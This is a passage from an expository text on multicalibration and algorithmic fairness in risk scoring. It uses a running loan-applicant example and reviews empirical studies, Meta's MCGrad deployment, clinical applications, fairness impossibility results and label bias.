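One simple test returns "yes" when the applicant is in H and repays. On last year's real outcomes, it returns "yes" for 136 of 10,000 applicants, or 1.36%. On outcomes simulated from the lender's original score of 0.60 for H, it would return "yes" for about 96, or 0.96%. The test detects the error if ε is below 0.004, the difference between these shares. With a score of 0.85 for H, the two shares match.

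The guarantee becomes stricter as the observer gets more access to the predictor.

| What the observer can use | A question it could investigate | Equivalent guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and outcomes | Does H contain too many repayers? | Multiaccuracy |
| The scores of those applicants as well | Do too many people in H with a score of 0.60 repay? | Multicalibration |
| Scores for any applicant the observer makes up | Does Nadia's score change if she applies at noon? | Stricter than multicalibration |
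| The program's code | How does the program calculate the score? | The strictest of the four |

The equivalences hold between closely related classes of tests and groups. Dwork and colleagues also prove, under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, that an observer who can query the predictor can run much more powerful tests than one who only sees past scores. They use this to argue that auditors of risk scores in the courts should at least be able to submit their own cases. But a predictor that passes these more powerful tests may have to be far more complex than the tests.

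A score can pass the tests without being true. A score of 0.85 passes if each of the 160 people in H had an 85% chance of repaying. It also passes if 136 were certain to repay and 24 were certain to default, with nothing in the data to separate them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) makes the same point about rain. If every day has a 50% chance of rain, the weather records look just as they would if God had picked the rainy days at random before the start of time.

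Outcome indistinguishability therefore guarantees only that no test in the chosen class can refute the scores using the recorded data. It does not guarantee that Nadia's true probability is 0.85, or even that she has one other than 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can learn an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection will detect.

### When two accurate models disagree

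Just as two multicalibrated models can disagree about Nadia, two models with the same overall accuracy might disagree about thousands of people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) cites a finding that methods that optimise only accuracy and fairness between groups can increase it.

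Roth and colleagues show that widespread disagreement is always a sign that somebody can improve at least one of the models. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than w. Stop if these people make up less than a share s of applicants.
2. Separate the people whom model A scores higher from those whom model B scores higher.
3. In both sets, compare each model's average score with the actual repayment rate.
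4. Pick the worst error, taking into account its size and how many people it affects, and shift that model's scores for that set by the amount of the error.
5. Start again with the corrected models.

Suppose model A gives 1,000 applicants a score of 0.82, model B gives them 0.62, and 72% repay. Both models are wrong by 0.10. The procedure lowers A's scores to 0.72. If w is 0.05, the remaining difference is still too large, so it raises B's scores to 0.72 as well. The lender would now approve these applicants whichever model it used.

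Like the multicalibration procedure, this one must end because each correction makes a model more accurate. One of the two sets in step 2 contains at least s/2 of all applicants. The models' averages there differ by more than w, so at least one of them must be w/2 or more away from the actual rate. Correcting an error of that size in a set that large reduces the model's mean squared error by at least (s/2) × (w/2)², or sw²/8. The procedure rounds its corrections, which can cost up to half of this gain. If B₁ and B₂ are the two models' mean squared errors at the start, then

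number of corrections ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (sw²)

With both errors at 0.1, and s and w at 0.05, the limit is 25,600 corrections. The original analysis puts the number of records at roughly log(1/δ)/(s³w²), or about 9.6 million when δ, the accepted chance of failure, is 0.05. Roth and Tolbert give a sharper estimate of about 34,000 for similar settings. Both figures leave out constants, but neither depends on how complicated the models are or how many facts the lender records.

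Roth and Tolbert conclude from this result that the reference class problem remains for a single prediction but does not multiply when a model makes predictions about many people. If two models disagree substantially about a large part of the population, plentiful data can be used to improve at least one of them. Predictive multiplicity persists in practice because developers usually search within one type of model, such as small decision trees, and the corrected model may not be of that type.

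Two models can agree and both be wrong. If models A and B both gave everyone in H a score of 0.60, the procedure would find no disagreement there and would leave the error uncorrected. Models with nearly equal scores, such as 0.69 and 0.71, can also lead to different decisions. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best decision for each person.

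Nadia could also be one of the few people to whom the models still give different scores. Roth and colleagues consider this objection for a man they call Kasey. Although they cannot determine his true probability, they can guarantee that few people are in his position. A lender could therefore afford to send such cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever score is more favourable. That would have meant eight extra loans for people like Nadia last year.

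### Overlooked or only lucky?

When a group does better than its scores implied, the model may have failed to capture something, or the group may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate luck with a forecast for ten winter days that gives an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the rainy city complains that her two sunny days were as sunny as the other city's, yet the forecast gave them a much higher chance of rain. But the forecaster did nothing wrong, because nobody could have picked out those two days beforehand.

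By the same test, the lender did overlook H, but the eight people in H who had just changed jobs are harder to judge. A rule could have picked them out in advance, but five repayments out of eight are weak evidence of how likely they were to repay. If each of them had a 55% chance of repaying, five or more would repay 48% of the time. If each had an 85% chance, five or fewer would repay 11% of the time. The lender could test the same rule on later applicants, since a real strength would recur more reliably than luck.

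People may also do well because of something the lender never asked about, such as a permanent employment contract, and their success then looks like luck in the lender's data.

### What Nadia could claim after a refusal

Suppose the lender's model is multicalibrated and gives Nadia a score of 0.55. She can demand evidence about people like her, but she cannot infer from the guarantee that her score is right or use it to prove that her true chance of repaying is 85%. If the lender gave 0.55 to 40 people in H and 85% of them repaid, it would have broken its promise, because the definition allows exceptions for only 16 of the 160. If only eight people in H received that score, the lender may have kept its promise and still be wrong about her.

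Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable" model, which would let outsiders press such claims. The lender sets aside some records, and anyone may submit a rule that defines a group. If the group is large enough and its average score is far enough from its actual repayment rate, the program accepts the challenge and corrects the scores. Otherwise, it rejects the challenge. Adding random noise to the test, as in the multicalibration procedure, lets the lender reuse the same records for a very large number of challenges.

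A charity that challenged the original scores for H could show that 40 more people repaid than the model predicted. For the eight people like Nadia, a score of 0.55 predicts 4.4 repayments and there were five, a surplus of only 0.6. The program would almost certainly reject a challenge based on that surplus, but the rejection would not show that the score was correct. The proposal to protect individuals without first identifying their groups has the same problem, because one person's record rarely shows whether a refusal was a mistake.

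Nadia may do better to ask for a review and bring the contract for her new job. The contract would give the lender a reason to compare her with people who had moved to secure jobs instead of with everyone who had recently changed employer, though it would not reveal her true probability of repaying.

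## What multicalibration has achieved in trained and deployed models

Multicalibration has little to correct in many ordinary models, at least in the groups that researchers have tested. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, the first systematic test on real data. They trained more than 1,000 models on tabular data about people and ran multicalibration algorithms on them more than 40,000 times, then did a smaller set of experiments with images and text.

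### A test on nine datasets

The five tables, each with between 11,000 and 200,000 records, covered incomes in California, a Portuguese bank's sales calls, credit card defaults in Taiwan, mortgage applications in Texas and medical visits by American households. Two other datasets contained images (celebrity faces and slides of lymph tissue), and two contained text (online comments and Amazon reviews). The models ranged from simple decision trees to a fine-tuned language model. For each dataset, the researchers chose at most 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women, married card holders over 60 or comments that mention Muslims. They judged each model by the group with the largest average gap between scores and outcomes.

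They compared three approaches:

- ordinary training with no correction
- ordinary training followed by plain recalibration, which adjusts the scores without looking at groups
- ordinary training followed by a multicalibration algorithm, either Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original or a newer one from 2023

Small neural networks, random forests and logistic regression usually produce calibrated scores anyway, and they gained almost nothing from multicalibration on three of the five tabular datasets, where the worst group's error fell by at most 0.01. On the Texas mortgage data, however, it fell by 0.03 to 0.05. Models that usually produce poor probabilities, such as naive Bayes, almost always improved by 0.05 or more, but plain recalibration often helped them nearly as much. One form of plain recalibration, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the outcome rate among people with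 similar scores, while keeping the scores in order. These are the worst-group errors for the medical survey, the smallest dataset.

| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

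The last column is the same for every model, even though the method is supposed to correct each one. This is probably because the researchers tried giving the algorithm different shares of the training data, and giving it all of the data apparently worked best on this dataset. That left no data for training a model, so every household started with a score of 0.5. The resulting scores led to correct predictions 83.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. Predicting "fewer than ten visits" for every household would have been right about 83% of the time.

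The method's main drawback is that it needs data that could otherwise be used for training. A neural network fits its training records so closely that its scores look accurate for every group in them. Its errors show up only in records it has not seen, so a developer has to hold some back for the correction. In the mortgage data, reducing the worst group's error lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 2%. The algorithms also needed a lot of tuning. The newer one needed at least 15 different settings to do its best across 30 experiments, and a search for good settings took one to two hours with 100,000 records.

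Multicalibration did better on images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumours in tissue slides. For online comments it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend first trying plain recalibration, which is fast and needs no tuning.

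That advice is sensible for the groups they tested, but it would not help H. Isotonic regression uses only the score, and everyone in G has a score of 0.60, so it must give all 400 of them the same new score. It can correct a group's scores only if the group's errors resemble those of everyone else with the same scores. This was probably true of many of the tested groups. In the tabular datasets, the models had the features that defined the groups, so ordinary training could take them into account. In the image datasets, the groups were defined by information the models lacked, such as which hospital had supplied a slide, and correction helped more. Similarly, when Ye and Li removed the gender and ethnicity columns in simulations, a linear model's errors for groups grew.

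### Correcting scores without a list of groups

The algorithms in that test needed a list of groups. Researchers at Meta have developed a method, described in *MCGrad* and known by the same name, that needs only a list of features. It starts with the scores of a finished model:

1. Set aside some records for validation.
2. Use the other records to train a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects part of the error left by the trees before it. The trees can use the listed features and also the current score.
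3. Add the trees' corrections to the current scores, on a logarithmic scale that keeps the results between 0 and 1. Then multiply by a constant, usually slightly above 1, because the trees correct too cautiously.
4. Calculate the log loss on the validation records. This measure penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, and penalises confident mistakes most.
5. If the log loss has fallen, go back to step 2 with the new scores. If it has risen, discard the last round and stop.
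6. Run the chosen number of rounds again on all the records.

The corrections in one round can create new errors, so the method often needs several rounds. It ran for 20 to 35 rounds on four of the larger test datasets. If the first round worsens the validation results, the method leaves the original model unchanged.

The default settings limit which groups the method can find. Each tree sorts people into at most five sets, so it can combine up to four conditions, just enough to describe H. But each set must contain at least 160 records. H has exactly 160 members, so a tree could isolate it in the final run, which uses all the records. If H had one fewer member, the method could correct it only together with other people, and the correction would be a compromise between H and them. Meta's researchers chose these defaults by testing different settings on 35 of the company's own datasets.

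They also compared the method with three others on 11 public datasets, starting each time from a logistic regression. They measured the error in named groups, such as those Hansen and colleagues had used, and in many groups that a program generated by combining features. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error.

| Method | Generated groups | Named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
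| Boosted trees with a list of groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The two methods that use a list of groups received only the named groups, and their gains hardly carried over to the generated ones. This suggests that protecting a few familiar groups may not protect people like those in H. Meta's method did about equally well on both kinds of group, without the advantage of knowing the named ones.

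*MCGrad* says these results contradict Hansen and colleagues, because isotonic regression did poorly and predictions improved instead of getting worse. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because on the medical survey and the Taiwanese credit data, which both teams used, Meta's method reduced the error by only 2.8% and 4%. Its largest reduction, 93%, came on a dataset with 3.2 million records. The measure it used also reflects the strength of the statistical evidence for an error, so the same error counts for more in a larger dataset. Both sets of results are consistent with multicalibration being most useful to organisations with a lot of data.

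### What Meta's deployment numbers measure

Meta now uses the multicalibration method MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. For 27 of these models, it ran live A/B tests comparing a version with MCGrad to the existing version, which used Platt scaling, a simple recalibration that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. The MCGrad version did better by a statistically significant margin in 24 of the tests, and Meta adopted it in those cases.

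On another of its platforms, Meta evaluated models with and without the method on test data in two periods. One measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, and recall is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags.

| Measure | Improved, first period (120 models) | Median change | Improved, second period (65 models) | Median change |
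|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 88.7% | −1.39% | 80.3% | −0.86% |
| Precision-recall area | 76.7% | +0.32% | 75.4% | +0.06% |
| Calibration error | 86.0% | −54% | 86% | −58% |

The typical model became much better calibrated but only slightly better at prediction. Since the comparison was with uncalibrated models, plain recalibration might have achieved some of the same gain. A minority of models got worse. In the worst tenth, calibration error rose by at least 7.6% in the first period and 26% in the second. Meta's researchers traced most of a sample of these cases to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing a model on different populations.

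All these figures measure how well the models predict across everyone they score, so they would show very little about H. Suppose the lender raised H's scores from 0.60 to 0.85. The log loss for H would fall from about 0.57 to 0.42, but H makes up only 1.6% of applicants, so the average over all 10,000 would fall by about 0.0024. If the average had been 0.41, as it was for the logistic regressions in the public tests, that would be a 0.6% improvement. A model could easily improve by more than that without any change for H. The deployment results do not show how accurate the scores became for any particular group, or whether anyone received something that the old model would have denied them.

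### Risk scores in hospitals

Clinical studies have looked at particular groups more directly. In 2020 Noam Barda and colleagues in Israel used multicalibration to build a model of the risk of dying from COVID-19 without data on individual patients. The next year they published corrections to two established risk scores, one for heart attacks and strokes and one for bone fractures. For each score they used the records of more than a million patients of the health organisation Clalit. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes their groups, which combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Each group had at least 5,000 members, or about 0.5% of the patients, which is smaller than H's share of the lender's applicants. The researchers checked the results on the 30% of patients whose records the algorithm had not used.

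This kind of correction improved calibration within groups, but all the patients came from the same organisation, and medical models often get worse when the time or place changes. Theory suggested that multiaccurate models would stay fair to groups under such changes. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) were the first to test this on medical models, in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*.

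In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. The data came from two emergency departments in Boston and covered 160,016 visits by adults and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. They applied multicalibration to broad groups, such as all women and all Black patients, and separately to combinations, such as Black women. They then measured the average calibration error in the combined groups.

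| Hospital | No correction | Correction for broad groups | Correction for combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Correcting the combined groups directly therefore worked better, and it hardly affected how well the models ranked patients overall. The remaining errors are much larger than the tolerance of 0.01 that the researchers set, but the algorithm applies that tolerance to the records it learns from, while the table reports errors on other visits. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because some groups were very small. American Indian and Alaska Native children, for example, accounted for only 28 visits. Like the Israeli researchers, Lett and colleagues worked with past records, so their results do not show what would happen to patients if doctors relied on the corrected scores.

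### When some outcomes are missing

All these studies used records that included the outcomes, but a lender does not usually know whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* shows how to estimate and correct errors with less information. In one setting, the developer has some confirmed positive cases and a larger set of people whose outcomes are unknown.

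Suppose the lender knows that 8,000 of its 10,000 applicants would repay, but can identify only a random 1,000 of these repayers. H contains 136 of the 8,000, so about 17 of the 1,000 should be in H. Everyone in H has the same score, so the estimate is

error = (share of applicants who repay) × (share of known repayers in H) − (share of applicants in H) × (their score)

= 0.80 × 0.017 − 0.016 × 0.60 = 0.004

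This is H's true error, weighted by the group's size, and the lender could find it without knowing which other members of H would default. The method also works without individual outcomes if the developer has two sets of people, perhaps from two regions, with different, known repayment rates. The developer must then assume that repayers in one set resemble repayers in the other, and that the same is true of defaulters.

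In experiments on real data, these estimates could come close to the errors measured with complete outcomes. Corrections based on incomplete outcomes could also improve models trained on complete ones. The experiments used a fixed set of easily interpretable groups.

However, the method would not help a lender that kept refusing G. The lender's confirmed repayers would all be people it had approved, not a random sample, and none would be in H. The formula would then give 0 − 0.0096, and the lender would conclude that H's score of 0.60 was too high.

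### Confidence in a language model's answers

Researchers have also used multicalibration to estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. The groups here are sets of answers instead of people. In 2024, Gianluca Detommaso and colleagues corrected confidence scores so that they would be accurate within each topic, such as medicine. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found that topics can hide the same kind of error as G does.

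One study tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On multiple-choice questions about computer security, the model's corrected confidence averaged 76.1%, close to its accuracy of 74.7%. But when its reasoning had considered several plausible answers, it was right only half the time, although its confidence averaged 75.6%. On the remaining questions it was right 90.6% of the time. The figures imply that there were only 34 answers in the first group and 53 in the second, so the rates are imprecise, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

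Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups that depend on how the model reasoned, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On four sets of questions, this reduced the average squared error of the confidence scores by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. The reasoning groups alone also worked better than topics alone on three of the four sets. People had to write the questions that defined these groups, and another language model applied them to each answer. The method also needs correct answers for a representative sample, so a predictor fitted to trivia questions may not work for questions about politics.

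### Testing for groups that nobody can list

Most of these results are about groups that someone chose in advance, and good results on those groups may be weak evidence about groups no one has named. One solution is to have a program generate the groups. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, choose a feature at random, split people at its middle value, keep one half at random and repeat until very few people are left. They use every set produced along the way as a test group.

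One test used a survey of 10,680 households in Orange County, California, and a model that predicted whether a household had a tablet computer. After isotonic regression, the scores showed no sign of miscalibration overall. But in one of up to 1,000 generated groups, the error was 4.5 times the standard deviation expected from chance. By a standard approximation, chance would produce an error that large in at least one of 1,000 groups at most about 2.5% of the time. The group was defined by the language spoken at home, the sexes of the householders, whether the survey's staff had filled in a missing answer about telephones, and two technical weights from the survey's design. Probably no one would have thought to propose this group for a fairness test.

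Searching so many groups makes the largest raw error a noisy measure, because it usually belongs to a tiny group. When the researchers used data from all of California, the largest raw error rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after isotonic regression, which made the correction look harmful. They prefer to compare each group's error with the error expected by chance in a group of that size. By this measure, the worst error fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

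The adjustment makes the test more reliable but less sensitive to small groups. H's error of 0.25 is about 6.5 times its standard deviation, so it would stand out. If H had only 16 members and the same error, the ratio would be about 2. Chance alone produces an average ratio of about 1.6, so the test would probably miss an error just as serious for each of the 16.

Random generation would probably miss H anyway, because 1,000 groups are a tiny fraction of the 3.8 million that the lender's facts can describe. The test might still include a broader group in which some of the same error was visible. Researchers can also treat a known group as unnamed by leaving it off the list and checking it only after the correction. Meta's result for named groups comes close to this, because its method never received their definitions, but those groups were defined by familiar features such as race, sex and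 age. Researchers could make the test harder by planting an error in an odd combination of features in simulated data and checking whether the method found it.

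## Harms that remain when the scores are accurate

After the correction, the lender approves all 160 people in H and still refuses the other 240 people in G. Their score of 0.433 is accurate, because 104 of them would repay and 136 would not. Nothing in the lender's data separates the 104 from the 136, so multicalibration requires no further correction. The table compares G with 400 daytime applicants who all have an equally accurate score of 0.90.

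| | People | Score | Would repay | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 160 | 0.85 | 136 | 0 | 24 |
| Rest of G | 240 | 0.433 | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| All of G | 400 | 0.60 on average | 240 | 104 (43.3%) | 24 (15%) |
| Daytime group | 400 | 0.90 | 360 | 0 (0%) | 40 (100%) |

The guarantee has helped a lot, because before the correction the lender refused everyone in G who would have repaid. The lender still refuses 43.3% of them, but none of the daytime borrowers who would have repaid. (The 43.3% matches the score of 0.433 only because G happens to contain 240 repayers and 240 people outside H.)

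### Why accurate scores lead to unequal error rates

This kind of gap became widely known through COMPAS, a tool US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race.

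*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that both sides could be right. It considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. The last two conditions are versions of error-rate balance for scores. All three can hold together only if the predictor is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people with the outcome. The result also applies to human judges. Even approximate versions of the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

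Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average score of its repayers and b the average score of its defaulters. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b = b + p × (a − b)

If a and b are the same in two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

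p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (a − b)

When the base rates differ, a − b must therefore be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. The lender's scores are far from this. Repayers average 0.67 in G and 0.90 in the daytime group, while defaulters average 0.50 and 0.90.

Yes-or-no decisions involve a similar conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The scores are calibrated by construction, yet the groups' error rates differ across the range of thresholds. Using a separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates, but a lender would then approve some people and refuse others who have the same chance of repaying.

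Multicalibration covers millions of groups, most with different base rates, so unequal error rates are bound to be common. Equalizing the rates for every group could also be unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a college where the strongest students from one community apply to engineering, while the strongest from the general population apply to business. Scores might be balanced between the two populations overall, but forcing balance within each subject would hurt qualified applicants from both.

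Adding tests does not settle what is fair either. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of statistical criteria and still fail another. This is unsurprising for G, whose members differ from daytime applicants by definition. A lender cannot use the theorem to determine which of the differences wrong anyone.

### Two cities and 104 borrowers

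Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also use their example of rain forecasts for two cities to defend calibration. The forecasts of 80% and 20% were accurate but badly violated balance, because rainy days had very different forecasts in the two cities, and so did dry days. A forecaster who could not tell the days within a city apart could achieve balance only by giving both cities the same average forecast. A forecast of 50% everywhere would be wrong by 30 percentage points in each city.

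The researchers add that even the true probabilities are unlikely to be balanced. If a lender knew every applicant's exact chance of repaying, its error rates would probably still differ between groups. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that a model has overlooked anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman takes a similar view of the ratio between the two kinds of error. In G, the lender refuses 104 repayers and approves 24 defaulters, while in the daytime group the numbers are 0 and 40. Hellman would treat this difference as a reason to investigate, but not as unfair in itself.

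The example defends the forecaster well but the refusals less convincingly. Even when the forecast is accurate, the rainy city's hotels lose money on the two sunny days they stand empty. Somebody has to decide who bears the losses that uncertainty causes, and in G the 104 bear them. People may also default more often because of past discrimination, whereas a city's climate is nobody's fault. The encyclopedia describes Grant's idea of "evidentiary unfairness", which closely fits the 104. The idea is that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success, so the reliable ones among them struggle to show that they are reliable.

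Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say preferential treatment may be justified where a community's salaries are low because of historical discrimination. Someone who enforces balance could then admit that it departs from the true probabilities, "and purposely so". They consider such "corrective discrimination" important in many settings, but they see multicalibration as a different tool.

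The right fairness measure also depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal rates of false alarms for a decision to detain someone. Calibration matters most for a score that a doctor reads before choosing a treatment threshold. A loan is harder to classify because a mistaken refusal hurts the applicant, while a mistaken approval can hurt both the applicant and the lender.

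### Correcting the decision instead of the score

A lender can help the 104 without falsifying their scores. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn suitably multicalibrated scores into decisions that meet many kinds of fairness constraint with close to the fewest possible errors. The method works for overlapping groups and needs only a modest number of applicants' records, with no further outcomes. The scores remain undistorted estimates of risk, and anyone can see how far the lender's decisions depart from them.

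The departure may be expensive. If 0.70 is the lender's break-even point, one default costs it as much as it earns on about 2.3 repaid loans. Approving the other 240 people in G would therefore cost the lender the profit on about 213 repaid loans, when its combined profit from H and the daytime group equals the profit on only 347.

Approval could also hurt some of the 240. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes accurate mortgage criteria to reach more Black applicants, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If the loans leave them worse off, his objection to unequal social patterns would be a reason to keep the stricter criteria, even though they produce a larger racial gap in lending. In the rest of G, defaulters outnumber repayers by 136 to 104, so the same worry applies unless the loans are small or the lender is lenient with late payers.

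Changing the consequences of a decision may resolve the conflict between fairness criteria. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who adjust their behaviour to how an institution will classify them. The institution first randomises some decisions so that both groups face the same error rates. It then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit, until both groups behave alike. This makes their base rates equal, which removes the conflict. The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups.

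A lender might try this by offering borrowers in G a larger discount for paying on time. They could respond to a discount written into their contract even if they didn't know they had been classified in G. But the discount would work only if it changed how many of them repay, which is doubtful if they default because they lose their jobs.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

So far the example has assumed that the lender's records correctly show who repaid. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Suppose the lender labels anyone who pays more than 30 days late as a defaulter. It sends reminders by post, and 64 of the 136 recorded defaulters in the rest of G never received theirs because they had just moved. Those 64 people paid in full, with interest, as soon as they found out their payments were overdue.

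By a sensible definition of repayment, 168 of the 240 people repaid, which is exactly 70% and enough for approval. The multicalibrated score is still 0.433, because only 43.3% are labeled "repaid". A richer class of groups would not help, because late-paying movers are mislabeled in every group that contains them. If an earlier model had given these people the correct score of 0.70, the procedure would have found a gap of 0.267 and wrongly lowered the score to 0.433.

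In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated to a biased label however strong the researchers made the bias. Balancing error rates does not solve this problem, because false positive rates, like calibration, are calculated on the assumption that the labels are true, as *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out. Multicalibration targets bias that arises while an algorithm learns from the data, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues themselves say that it does not address "unfair" data.

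In the best-known real case, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients who were equally ill. A model can predict costs accurately for both groups and still underestimate how much help Black patients need. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that removing this bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, but companies often predict what is easy to record instead of what they care about. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of arrests, which depend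 on where police patrol, and diagnoses, which patients with poor medical care may never receive.

Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the records. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%. In the lending example, someone would have to look at the late payers' accounts and ask what "default" ought to mean.

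A correct label can also reflect an unjust world. Whether people repay a loan depends partly on how employers, landlords and courts treat them. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, study ways to convert a prediction about the real world into one about a better world. No records exist from the better world, so they work out exactly when such a prediction can be learned from real outcomes alone. Anyone using the result must first specify how the better world would change people's chances, which is a moral and factual judgement that the data cannot supply.

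### What each account can still object to

The philosophical and legal accounts of wrongful treatment differ in how much of the wrong they attribute to inaccuracy. The last column of the table gives each account's explanation for the rest.

| Account | What multicalibration can reduce | What can remain | Source of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mistaken refusals of people in H | Refusals of 104 people who would repay | Decision, sometimes the label |
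| Disrespect | Neglect of evidence the lender already holds | Indifference to the people it refuses | Decision |
| Demeaning meaning | Very little | An insulting rule, even if it predicts well | Decision |
| Freedom | Burdens that do not even help the lender | Having to plan around a trait that predicts default | Decision |
| Unequal social relations | Exclusion caused by errors | Accurate sorting that preserves a hierarchy | Decision and label |
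| Systematic disadvantage | Repeated refusals of H | Repeated refusals of the same 104 people | Repetition |
| Artificial immutability | Unreliable inferences about groups in C | Rules that people cannot see or plan around | Opacity |

Multicalibration does the most to address harm, but it gives an error the same weight whether the person affected is rich or has nowhere else to borrow.

A lender that searches millions of groups for errors can no longer ignore people with old phones on the grounds that checking their scores isn't worth the effort. This removes one sign of disrespect, but the disrespect itself may remain, since the lender may run the search only to satisfy a regulator. The search does even less about demeaning rules, because a rule can insult people no matter how accurately it predicts.

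Under Moreau's freedom account, a lender has a better excuse when its scores are accurate, but applicants who know about the rule still bear the burden of planning around it.

Eidelson explains why accurate predictions can preserve a social hierarchy more strongly than the underlying facts would. Members of a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to have less in common with other successful people, so their success is harder to predict. In the example, G contains 240 of the two groups' 600 repayers, so a lender that could see the future would give G 40% of the loans. The corrected lender gives G 160 of 560 loans, or 28.6%. Multicalibration raised G's share from zero, but if G were a disadvantaged ethnic group, Eidelson would object to the remaining shortfall. He would also object to the 40% share, because G makes up half of the applicants.

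Repeated refusals can become more common as scores improve. Suppose five lenders use crude models with independent errors, and each has an 80% chance of refusing a given member of the 104. She has a 67% chance that at least one will approve her. If all five switch to the same accurate score of 0.433 and the same threshold, her chance falls to zero. H gains from the switch, because every lender now approves its members. Under the account based on systematic disadvantage, whether the 104 suffer discrimination depends on how long this pattern lasts, which the guarantee for any single model does not determine.

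Artificial immutability also remains after multicalibration. An applicant learns no more about a multicalibrated model than about the old one, and the added corrections may make the rule harder to explain. Retraining can change those corrections before she has time to adapt. Multicalibration makes Wachter's demand for reliable inferences more concrete by specifying groups for which they must be reliable, but it does not address her other demands, such as transparency and stability.

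Some critics object to deciding people's futures by prediction at all. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the practice "predictive optimization" and argue that it is presumptively illegitimate, meaning that whoever uses it has to justify it. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages to test this view against real systems. Improving a score might address some of their concerns, but it cannot justify using a score to make the decision.

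### One standard for groups with different histories

Multicalibration applies the same tolerance to every group in C, including Black women and people with old phones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as an advantage, partly because the method does not single out groups by sensitive traits for special treatment, which can be illegal. It also suits groups that nobody knows about, such as H, which has no history that could have put it on a list.

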